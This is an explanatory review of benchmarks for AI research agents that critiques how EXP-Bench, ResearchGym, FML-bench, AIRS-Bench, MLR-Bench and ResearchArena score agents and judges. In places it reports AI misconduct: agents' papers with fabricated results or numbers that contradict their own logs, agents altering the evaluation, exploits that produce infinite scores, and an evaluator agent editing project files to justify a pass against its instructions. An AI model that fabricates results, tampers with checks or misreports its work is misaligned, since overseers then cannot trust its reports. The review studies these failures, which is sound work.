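The first figure is puzzling because Kon and colleagues say that, before executing any code, they discarded submissions that failed the integrity check. All executed tasks should therefore have passed it. They don't explain the difference.

The drop from 3.7% to 0.4% is more informative because it shows that in about nine out of ten cases where the design and conclusion were correct, the agent hadn't implemented the experiment correctly. A grader that checked only the plan and the answer would have accepted all of these. However, the size of each drop depends on the order of the conditions, so the table can't show which part of the work was hardest. If implementation came first, the largest drop might come there.

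Kon and colleagues also argue that conjunctive scores are more reliable because they vary less. Some of that stability results from the lower pass rate. If 21% of tasks pass, the standard deviation of the individual results (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is 0.41. If 1.4% pass, it is only 0.12, because almost every result is 0. Low variance alone doesn't make a score informative, since a score that failed every agent on every task would have no variance but couldn't distinguish between agents.

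Even the strictest score doesn't require the agent's conclusion to follow from its own results. The judge compares the conclusion with the published one. An agent could run a correct experiment, ignore its output, guess the right answer and still be counted as solving the task. Another agent might honestly report a result that differs from the paper's, perhaps because it used a smaller dataset, and fail. A better condition would require the conclusion to agree with the numbers from the agent's own run, with a separate score for agreement with the paper.

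### Where the agents failed

The judge wrote an explanation for each score. Kon and colleagues used a language model to sort 3,238 observations from these explanations into 361 types of failure. The most common types at each stage include:

| Stage | Failure | Share of failures at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Left out required variables | 19.8% |
| Design | Gave incomplete or misclassified variables | 16.1% |
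| Implementation | Left out essential components | 39.7% |
| Execution | Wrong software environment or dependencies | 29.4% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts or files | 23.8% |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.2% |
| Conclusion | Wrong interpretation | 19.7% |

The percentages add up to about 100 within each stage, so the 39.7% is a share of implementation failures, although the paper presents it as a share of all failures. Comparing it with the 16.1% doesn't show that agents found coding harder than design.

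The missing components were often central to the experiment. Some agents left out techniques that make a trained model more robust, and others submitted configuration files without the code to prepare the data. Execution failures had more mundane causes. Sometimes a basic library such as PyTorch was missing, and in another case a script tried to load a version of MogaNet, an image-recognition network, under a name that wasn't in the software library.

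The categories overlap, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. For instance, "missing dependency" accounts for 11.9% of the execution failures but is listed separately from environment and dependency errors, which account for 29.4%. Together they make up 41%, which makes the software environment by far the biggest obstacle to running the code.

Conclusions failed more often because something was missing than because the agent misread its results. This may explain why the conclusion scores were so low even though many answers were easy to guess.

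### Inability or strict conditions

A score of 0.5% could mean that the agents can't do experiments, or that the conditions are so strict that adequate experiments fail. The best evidence that the agents can't do them is the partial scores, which give credit for incomplete work. The best agent still met only 35% of the code requirements on average, so relaxing the conjunctive score a little would not have shown these agents to be competent researchers.

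The time limit may not fully explain the agents' results. Agents had up to 40 minutes per task and four Nvidia A40 graphics processors, or 2.7 *GPU-hours* (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). One paper, on attacks against language models, supplies 12 of the tasks, and the benchmark's notes list about 55,000 GPU-hours for all of that paper's experiments. But many other papers need only one graphics processor, and the HEAL task uses a model that is already trained. Three-quarters of o3-mini's runs ended within 34 minutes, before the limit.

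A longer time limit might still help agents that use it well. Wu et al. (2026) report that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results on *InnovatorBench*. Kon and colleagues found little correlation between running time and performance, but they compared different agents under the same limit. To find out whether time was the problem, they would have to give the same agent several hours.

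Requiring an experiment to meet every condition also hides some successes. On nine tasks about causality, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code ran for eight and was both appropriate and working for six. Four of its conclusions were correct. Yet none of the nine tasks counted as solved, and its designs matched only 37% of the reference on average. An agent whose code carries out the right experiment has already made most of the important design decisions. If its written design still fails, the fault may lie more in the description than in the experiment.

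Full marks are hard to get even for a good agent, because each task has about 28 graded items. An agent that got each item right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get full marks on only 24% of tasks.

The items also differ in importance. One of the 14 code requirements in the HEAL task is to save pictures of the detections from time to time. An agent that did everything else would get 93% for implementation but fail the task. The requirement is fair, because the instructions mention the pictures, but it is irrelevant to whether HEAL tolerates position errors. It would make more sense to leave such items out of the conjunctive score.

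The definition of a correct design is also unclear. The paper describes D as the share of the reference criteria that the agent meets, but the judge's instructions are to count how many of the agent's items match the reference and return "the percentage of correct items". If the reference has eight variables and the agent lists all eight plus two more, it scores 100% by the first definition but could score 80% and fail the task by the second. The failure list includes "irrelevant procedural additions" (7.6% of the design failures), which suggests that the judge sometimes penalised extra items.

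Having only one reference design creates a similar problem. The original HEAL script pairs the errors, so 0.2 metres goes with 0.2 degrees, and tests four settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version tested all 16 combinations, which is arguably more thorough but takes four times as long. The instructions allow either reading, and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters. The judge is supposed to focus on what the code achieves and tolerate different file or function names, but "naming inconsistencies" still appear among the implementation failures.

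Kon and colleagues do not report comparing the grades from their judge, o3-mini, with people's grades. PaperBench's judge also used o3-mini, and it agreed with people least often about code. In EXP-Bench, o3-mini also extracted the tasks and was one of the models tested. As the judge, it may have favoured answers worded like its own, which could have contributed to its high conclusion score. Grading a sample of submissions by hand, or with another company's model, would test this.

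The 0.5% is therefore reasonable evidence that the agents of early 2025 rarely completed an experiment in the way the benchmark required, but it is a poor estimate of how often they could do the main part of the work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 14.9% for appropriate code that runs is a better estimate, though it depends on what the judge considered appropriate and covers only about half of the tasks.

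The abstract for the ICLR presentation of *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still gave 461 tasks, 51 papers and the 0.5% success rate. It named no newer models, and we found no scores for them elsewhere. Agents have since become much better at installing software and running existing code, as the results on CORE-Bench show, so they would probably make fewer of the execution errors that were so common on EXP-Bench. But a high conjunctive score also requires implementing the right experiment, and even the best agent on PRBench in March 2026 had no complete reproductions.

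## Testing research ideas by trying them out

In EXP-Bench, the agent carries out an experiment with a given method. In other benchmarks, the agent has to think of a method itself, implement it and beat a baseline. The designers of these benchmarks take a published paper or a past competition and keep the data, the baselines and the evaluation code, but withhold the method that did best.

The grader measures only how well the method performs, so the agent doesn't have to match a reference solution. It can rediscover the original authors' idea or try something they never considered. Their result is still a useful comparison because it shows that an improvement of that size is possible.

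### Ratings before and after the experiment

Two studies led by Chenglei Si of Stanford University suggest that when experts or an LLM judge rate ideas from their descriptions, the ratings are a poor guide to how well the ideas work when tried. Rating descriptions, as MLR-Bench does at one stage, is much cheaper than trying the ideas out.

In the earlier study, 49 researchers wrote project ideas in natural language processing, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent retrieved related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the agent's ideas more novel than the researchers'.

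Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and the model had generated the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from the topics they preferred and could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. The table shows the average ratings out of 10.

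| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped more than the human ideas on every rating, and all four differences are statistically significant. It is less clear that the human ideas were better in the end. If each review counts as a separate observation, the human ideas lead significantly on everything in the table except novelty. But four or five reviewers read each project, and their opinions of the same paper aren't independent. If the reviews are averaged into one score per idea, none of the final differences is significant.

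The participants' changes don't explain much of the drop. They made about three changes per project, such as using a different dataset or a newer model. Six of the model's ideas called for human evaluation, which the participants replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. The result held when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas.

A better explanation is that reviewers often assumed an untested idea would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once they had results, reviewers could see that a method hardly beat a simple prompt, and they noticed missing baselines and high computing costs.

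Most correlations between an idea's ratings before and after execution were weak. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The experts therefore had trouble telling which ideas would succeed, even among those from the same source.

The study covers only one model from 2024 and only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and we found no replication with a newer model. People working on the model's ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on the human ideas. This difference may have slightly affected the papers, but reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups.

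### An automatic executor

The 43 projects took more than 4,400 hours of skilled work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, also led by Si, describes a program that tries out ideas without human help. A language model receives an idea and the baseline code and writes ten versions of the necessary changes. If a version doesn't fit into the existing code, the model gets the error message and can revise it up to twice. The program takes the first version that fits, finds available graphics processors and runs the experiment.

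The team used it on two problems. The *pre-training* problem is a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun in which every run lasts 25 minutes and the score depends on the loss at the end. The *post-training* problem starts with a finished model of 1.5 billion parameters and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the model to solve math problems. The task is to find a better algorithm or better settings.

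Most ideas from the strongest models led to code that ran. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented 50 of its own ideas for each problem, 90% of the pre-training ideas and 84% of the post-training ideas produced a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, 78% and 42% did. An idea can therefore fail because of its implementation. Code that runs may also implement the wrong thing, as in EXP-Bench.

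The team then tested whether models could learn from the results. In an *evolutionary search*, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds, starting with a random batch. In later rounds, it generated some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to be completely new. The best post-training idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

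The lead over the student is too small to mean much, because 69.4% is the best score from hundreds of attempts, and the search selected it using the same questions it was scored on. The gain over the baseline is far larger than such selection could produce.

In pre-training, the search cut the time to reach the speedrun's target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The human record in December 2025 was 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mostly stopped improving early.

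Reinforcement learning worked less well. The team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas and rewarded it according to the results, giving zero for ideas that failed to run. The average reward rose, but the best reward in each round didn't. On the pre-training task, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

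Much of the rise in the average reward may have come from more ideas running, not from better ideas. The pre-training reward is 1 divided by the loss, so an idea that matches the baseline loss of 3.255 earns 0.307. If every idea that ran had earned 0.307, the average would have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 if the share of ideas that ran had grown from 63% to 80%. Rewarding the average idea also encourages safe ideas, while a researcher usually wants one excellent idea.

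### Competitions and withheld methods

In this executor, language models propose ideas for two fixed problems. Benchmarks also test ideas by running them, but they cover more problems and let the agent run its own experiments.

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven machine-learning research competitions. Each competition supplies a baseline and the scores of people who seriously tried to beat it. An agent is scored on the fraction of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry that it closes. This is the FSR with competition scores in place of training times.

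The best agent used gemini-exp-1206, an experimental Google model, and closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry. If the baseline had an accuracy of 60% and the best human entry 80%, the agent would reach 61.9%. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that a task had a limit of about five hours and cost about $2. We found no scores for newer models.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge how innovative the agents' methods were. Its judgments didn't match how well the methods performed, which fits what Si and colleagues found for human reviewers.

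Garikaparthi and colleagues built the ResearchGym benchmark by removing the new method from each of five 2025 papers. It has 39 sub-tasks, which usually test the method on another dataset or in another setting, and each paper has one primary sub-task. The main agent, GPT-5 in the team's own scaffold, had 12 hours, one graphics processor and $10 for model use. It could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers.

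The agent beat the baseline on the primary sub-task in only one of 15 runs, and it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on a paper about explaining predictions for time series, such as sensor readings. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that it surpassed the original authors' method, but that holds for only one of the two metrics:

| Metric | Baseline | Original authors' method | Agent's best run |
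|---|---|---|---|
| CPD (A) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| CPD (Z) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The reported improvement of 11.5% over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain on one metric and an 8% loss on the other. The agent's method may still be valuable, but someone who cared about the second metric would be better off with the baseline.

To test whether the agent lacked good ideas or had trouble carrying them out, the team gave it a short description of the original authors' idea, without code or settings. The average ratio of the agent's score to the authors' rose from 0.39 to 0.53. On two papers, the agent got the idea to work but scored below the baseline. On the reinforcement-learning paper, it understood that it had to train a model to generate extra training data, but its model never generated any. The agent scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the authors.

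Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was the greater obstacle. That seems right for these agents, although the published results with a hint cover only one run per paper.

The agents' ideas were also rather uniform. Although they were free to invent their own methods, in more than 20 runs on the paper about *continual learning* (learning new classes without forgetting the old ones), every method combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing important parameters. The agents seldom searched the literature for inspiration, though the instructions encouraged it.

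Results usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the outcome. In one run with Claude Code, the training crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times over the rest of the day and noticed that the time hadn't changed, but decided that the output was probably delayed.

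The team also gave two newer agents 24 hours and $20 per paper. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 on average, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.24. These averages count each paper without a valid result as zero. The baselines score between 0.83 and 0.99 on the same scale, so by these figures neither agent beat any of them. We found no ResearchGym scores for later models.

### Comparing search strategies with the same tools

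One agent may beat another because it chooses experiments better or just because it has a better code editor. *FML-bench* separates these causes by giving all agents the same editor and the same program for running experiments, so they differ only in how they decide what to try next. Its 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and robustness, and each starts from an established baseline.

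A run consists of 100 steps, each of which executes the experiment once. Each execution takes at most 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so a run can last almost three days. The agent sees only the results on *validation data*, which it may use to choose between versions of its method. At the end, the benchmark takes the version with the best validation result and measures it once on separate test data.

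The developers compared six agents, all using GPT-5.4, with three runs per task. The AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a tree of experiments and keeps a written journal, had an average normalised improvement of 0.193. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation result, averaged 0.192. The other four agents did clearly worse, and the one with the most theoretically grounded search method came last.

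Autoresearch did well on tasks where many small changes help and got stuck on tasks where few do. The developers therefore built an agent that starts with the simple strategy and tries several directions at once when progress stops. It beat the other six agents, but they designed it after studying these results, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

The shared editor makes the comparison fairer but less realistic. It makes each edit with a single model call and doesn't use error messages from the code to correct the edit. Much of the strength of an agent like Claude Code comes from responding to those messages, so its ranking under these conditions might be weak evidence of how useful it is with its own tools.

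### Starting without a baseline

In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) also withhold the baseline code. Each of their 20 tasks specifies a problem, a dataset and a metric, and the agent has to write a program that trains a model and predicts the answers for the test data. They compare the agent's score with the best published result they could find. They prepared about 100 tasks and kept those they considered practical and accurate.

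The agent gets 24 hours on an H200 graphics processor, and the team repeats each task ten times. In February 2026, agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The agents used models that were already fairly old, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Newer systems do better. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 90.9% on a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to, above the published best of 85.4%. On a task that involves finding relevant code, its system averaged 0.50, below the published best of 0.61.

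Beating a published result doesn't necessarily take a new idea. The results used for comparison date from 2020 to 2025, and agents may use pretrained models from the internet. An agent could beat an older result by applying a standard method to a model that the original researchers didn't have.

### Putting different metrics on one scale

An average over tasks makes sense only if the scores are comparable. In a benchmark by the company Bespoke Labs, Claude Opus 5 scores 70.67% on a bird classification task and 41.28 decibels on a video generation task. Because the units differ, designers *normalise* the scores (convert them to a common scale) before averaging them.

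AIRS-Bench uses a logarithmic scale. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, give the formula as

$$\text{NS}=\frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{best}})-\phi(s_{\min})},\qquad \phi(s)=-\log_{10}\lvert s-s_{\text{opt}}\rvert$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, $s_{\min}$ the worst score of any agent, $s_{\text{best}}$ the best published score, and $s_{\text{opt}}$ the best possible score. The function $\phi$ depends on how far a score is from perfect. The worst agent gets 0 and the best published result gets 1.

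Suppose the worst accuracy is 0.50, the best published accuracy is 0.95 and a perfect one is 1. An agent reaches 0.90. The distances from perfect are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, so the values of $\phi$ are 0.30 for the worst score, 1.30 for the best and 1.00 for the agent's. The agent's normalised score is

$$\frac{1.00-0.30}{1.30-0.30}=0.70$$

On a linear scale, the score would be (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.89. The logarithmic scale gives a lower score here because the agent still makes twice as many errors as the best published method. Each halving of the errors adds 0.30 to the score, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75. The logarithmic scale makes sense when the last errors are the hardest to remove.

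A perfect result has a distance of 0 and therefore an infinite score. AIRA_2 received one on a task where the best published result was 96.2%, and the paper says that infinite scores usually come from unfair solutions. A single exploit can therefore make an average meaningless unless someone caps or removes the infinite score.

The score also depends on the weakest agent. If another agent had an accuracy of 0.10, the score for an accuracy of 0.90 would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. Scores can be safely compared between papers only if the papers use the same minimum.

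FML-bench instead divides the improvement over the baseline by the full range of the metric:

$$\hat{p}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{baseline}}}{\lvert p_{\text{best}}-p_{\text{worst}}\rvert}\right)$$

In this formula, $p_{\text{best}}$ and $p_{\text{worst}}$ are the theoretical limits, such as 1 and 0 for accuracy. Any result below the baseline counts as 0. This can make luck look like progress, because an agent that gains 0.04 in one run and loses 0.04 in the next averages 0.02.

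The choice of scale matters a great deal. The next table adds a baseline with an accuracy of 0.85 to the example above and treats the best published result as the top human entry.

| Benchmark | What the score compares | Agent at 0.90 | Unchanged baseline at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench | Gain over the baseline with the top human's gain | 0.50 | 0 |
| ResearchGym | Agent's result with the original authors' result | 0.95 | 0.89 |
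| FML-bench | Gain over the baseline with the full range of the metric | 0.05 | 0 |
| AIRS-Bench | Distance from perfect, on a logarithmic scale | 0.70 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.89 in ResearchGym could therefore mean that the agent achieved nothing. In the continual-learning task, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, which is 91% of the original paper's 88.0%, but the baseline it was given already reached 86.8%. The same result would be about −5 on MLRC-Bench's scale because the paper's method beat the baseline by only 1.3 points, so neither number is much use without the raw scores.

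Foster and colleagues report the latest AIRS-Bench averages, which are 0.684 for an agent with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and 0.729 when a second model predicts which of the agent's ideas is worth running. These averages are on a logarithmic scale, so they don't mean that the agents do 68% or 73% as well as people.

### Better settings or a better idea

An agent can raise a metric without a research idea, for example by trying different learning rates and batch sizes until something works better (*hyper-parameter tuning*). A benchmark meant to test research ideas would then reward agents for running more trials with more computing power.

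The executor study has the most direct evidence on how often this happens. A language model classified all the ideas from the evolutionary search as tuning if they only changed existing settings, or as algorithmic if they needed new code. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

| Problem and model | Share of tuning ideas | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
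| Post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training, GPT-5 | 15.4% | loss 3.195 | loss 3.170 |
| Pre-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | loss 3.208 | loss 3.208 |
| Pre-training, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | loss 3.147 | loss 3.141 |

Most ideas were algorithmic, and so were most of the best ones. But in pre-training, algorithmic ideas had only a tiny advantage over tuning. Opus's best algorithmic idea lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, and tuning alone achieved about 95% of that reduction. The best post-training result counts as tuning.

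The line between tuning and algorithmic changes is blurry, however. Sonnet's 69.4% depended on its discovery that GRPO worked better in this setup without two of its usual components. Many researchers would call that a finding. Turning off a component counts as tuning if the baseline code has a switch for it, but would count as an algorithmic change if it doesn't.

Held-out tests, like the one at the end of each FML-bench run, help show whether an agent's gain is real or came from picking the luckiest of many results. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and chance moves each validation result by about one percentage point, the best one will look about 2.5 points better than the baseline, but that gain should disappear on fresh test data. ResearchGym protects less well against this because agents can call the grader during a run and could keep whichever version happened to score best, although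 they averaged only about eight attempts per run.

A held-out test doesn't expose tuning, because a better learning rate usually helps on the test data too. To detect tuning, a grader needs an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverses one change at a time. Suppose an agent introduces a new loss, lowers the learning rate and raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. If the old loss with the lower learning rate reaches 82.5%, most of the gain came from the learning rate.

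A fair comparison would also give the baseline as many tuning attempts as the new method. This takes extra runs, and the main scores in ResearchGym, FML-bench and AIRS-Bench don't require it. Agents also rarely do it unprompted. Garikaparthi and colleagues often saw them change several things at once, or even alter the evaluation, so it was unclear what had helped.

Reading the code takes fewer resources and can at least show what the agent changed. In ResearchGym's one successful run, the review found that the agent's method differed from the original paper's. It measured how far the predicted class scored above the alternatives, averaged this over noisy copies of the data, and smoothed the result over time. This is clearly more than tuning, but without an ablation nobody knows which of the three parts produced the gain.

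## Judging open-ended projects from idea to paper

In the benchmarks described so far, the designers choose the problem, and there is usually a number to improve or reproduce. Other benchmarks give the agent a topic and let it decide what to study, run experiments and write a paper. Such a paper has no reference solution, and no single number measures its quality, so a person or a language model has to judge it. The results depend a lot on who judges and what material they have.

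### MLR-Bench's topics and stages

*MLR-Bench* takes its 201 tasks from workshops, small meetings on one subject, at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The task text is the workshop's own overview and list of topics. One workshop, for example, was about building trust in language models. The agent has to find a research question within that subject and work through four stages:

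1. *Idea*: a title, a motivation and a main idea in at most 200 words.
2. *Proposal*: a detailed research plan.
3. *Experiment*: code, runs and results.
4. *Paper*: a full write-up of the results.

Between the first two stages, a search model collects related papers for every agent.

The benchmark has two modes. In the single-stage mode, all models start a stage from the same material, which the developers drew at random from the previous stage's outputs. A model that produces poor ideas can therefore still score well on its proposals. In the end-to-end mode, one model produces the idea, the proposal and the paper, so its early mistakes carry over into later stages. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet always runs the experiments, so the end-to-end score of another company's model partly depends on Claude's performance.

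MLR-Bench tested ideas and proposals on all 201 of its tasks but carried only ten through to experiments. Its developers picked these ten by hand for their suitability. All ten come from ICLR 2025 workshops, and seven are about trustworthy AI. MLR-Bench is therefore a much smaller and narrower test of complete research projects than its 201 tasks suggest.

### Similar ideas, weak papers

The judge consists of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each scores the work from 1 to 10 on criteria such as clarity, novelty and soundness (whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the conclusions). Each also gives an overall score, and the benchmark averages the two. The table shows the overall scores from 2025.

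| Model | Ideas (201 tasks) | Proposals (201 tasks) | Finished papers (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 7.68 | 7.50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.11 | 8.02 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.96 | 8.04 | 4.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.03 | 8.04 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 8.11 | 8.17 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 8.08 | 8.16 | 3.75 |

The models' idea scores are close. Ministral, which has only 8 billion parameters, trails the best model by less than half a point, and the other five are within 0.15 points of each other. With 201 tasks, the standard error of each average is about 0.02, so some of these differences are probably real, but they are too small to matter when choosing a model.

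The Claude judge hardly distinguished between proposals. It gave an overall score of 8 to all 201 of o4-mini's proposals and all of Claude's own, though its instructions told it to "avoid giving high scores by default".

Finished papers scored far lower. They did well on clarity (7.40 to 7.75) and novelty (6.75 to 7.10), but their soundness scores were only 3.35 to 4.05, partly because many reported fabricated results. As in the experiments by Si and colleagues, promising ideas looked much weaker once someone had tried them. Claude had the second-lowest idea score of the six models but wrote the highest-scoring papers. Its lead over Gemini is only about twice the standard error, so ten tasks are too few for a firm ranking. We found no MLR-Bench scores for 2026 models.

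### Testing the judge

To test whether the judge can substitute for human reviewers, MLR-Bench's developers recruited ten researchers who had reviewed for major conferences. Two of them graded each paper independently, using the same criteria as the judge. The developers then compared the gap between the two reviewers' scores with the gap between the judge's score and a reviewer's.

The developers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the differences from both sets together by size and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They found no statistically significant difference between the sets for any of the five criteria, and take this as evidence that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

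The test can't establish that, because a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with equal disagreement. Data from a small sample may also be compatible with large differences. Suppose the judge's disagreement with people is 0.2 points larger than their disagreement with each other, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.0. The difference isn't significant, but it could still be as large as a full point. To show agreement, the developers would need an *equivalence test*, in which they decide beforehand how much extra disagreement is acceptable, say half a point, and then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

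Even a successful equivalence test wouldn't be enough to show that a judge is useful, because human reviewers often disagree widely. Suppose two reviewers give one paper a 3 and a 7, and another paper a 7 and a 3. They differ by 4 points each time, but a program that gives every paper a 5 without reading it differs from each reviewer by only 2. By this measure, the program agrees with the reviewers better than they agree with each other. A useful judge also has to rank good papers above bad ones, and a collection of mostly weak papers can't show whether it does.

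Comparing the scores of the two models that make up the judge is a better test, and the scores disagree badly. The developers compared MLR-Agent, their own scaffold, with the AI Scientist-v2 on the ten tasks. The table shows the average overall scores.

| Judge | AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average of the two | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Gemini scored the AI Scientist-v2 almost 3 points higher than MLR-Agent, while Claude scored MLR-Agent more than 2 points higher. Both gaps are over three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The averages look nearly tied because these opposite gaps mostly cancel out.

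One possible reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was grading its own work. It had run MLR-Agent's experiments, while the AI Scientist-v2 used o4-mini throughout. Gemini may also have been better at spotting fabricated results in MLR-Agent's papers. People can't tell these explanations apart from the scores alone, but they could by checking the disputed papers against the code.

Averaging can also make a judge look more accurate than either of its parts. For the three models' finished papers, Gemini's soundness scores average 2.3 and Claude's 5.2. Their combined score of 3.7 is closer to the human reviewers' average of 4.4, but only because Gemini was much harsher than the reviewers and Claude was more lenient. The human average is also an imperfect standard, since the reviewers mainly read the papers, while the judge also examined the code.

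### What changes when reviewers see the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of the manuscript alone with reviews that also drew on the code and logs. Its benchmark, ResearchArena, gives an agent a field of computer science, such as compiler optimization or computer vision, and short guidelines for each stage of the work. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers.

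The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Zhang and colleagues also inspected everything themselves. In the table, "contradicted" means the paper's numbers or methods didn't match the agent's own files, and "underpowered" means the experiments were too limited, for example because they used one small dataset.

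| Agent | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Contradicted | Underpowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Claude Code's papers looked about as good as human submissions when judged on the manuscript alone. The same reviewer's scores averaged 5.59 for 100 papers that ICLR 2025 accepted and 5.34 for 100 that it rejected.

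But those two averages are very close, which makes the comparison with human papers much less impressive. Given how widely the scores vary, the automatic reviewer would prefer a random accepted paper to a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICLR's human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, but that gap overstates how well they judge papers, because the conference uses their scores to decide which papers to accept.

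When the judging included the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. This fits the researchers' finding that Codex mostly wrote modest pilot studies with accurate numbers, while Claude Code was more ambitious but contradicted its own records more often. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. When they reran Codex on eight fields with more powerful graphics processors, its average score fell slightly.

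The drop in scores doesn't show how much the code mattered, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. For a cleaner comparison, the same reviewer would have to judge the same work with and without access to the code.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on top of Claude Code and tested it on 30 projects in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how the internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. An agent had repeated known research in ten of the projects and worked on open questions in another ten. People had written the code for the last ten.

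The evaluator fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It checks whether the claims match the evidence, reruns the code, tries to repeat the experiments without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. Its answers matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator had no access to the code or could read it but not run it.

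That is below the 50% agreement with people that coin tosses would give on yes-or-no questions. The restricted evaluators marked too many items as failed. This is partly due to the test's design, because some questions are about whether the code runs, and an evaluator that can't run it can't tell. The result is therefore strong evidence that reading code can't replace running it for questions about execution, but weaker evidence that running it improves other judgments, such as whether a conclusion follows from the results.

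Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and reported 51 more. If all 51 are real, the experts missed over a third of the known failures. If none are, 43% of the evaluator's reports were false alarms. Probably some are real and some are not. Some of the extra reports come from a different reading of the checklist, especially of what counts as redundant code. Others look like real failures that the experts missed. In one project, the agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and didn't say so in its report. The evaluator used the full dataset and got 0.72, while the human expert noticed nothing wrong.

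The human answers are a weak standard here too, because only one person graded each project and all three graders were study authors. The passing rule was also strict, since the evaluator ran three times and a mistake in any one run was enough to fail a sound item.

More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human repositories did. A failed check therefore doesn't distinguish an agent's work from a person's, and anyone using such a checklist to compare agents with people should grade both.

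An evaluator that can run code can also tamper with it. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes. ResearchArena uses a simpler defence, read-only access.

### Claims fixed in advance

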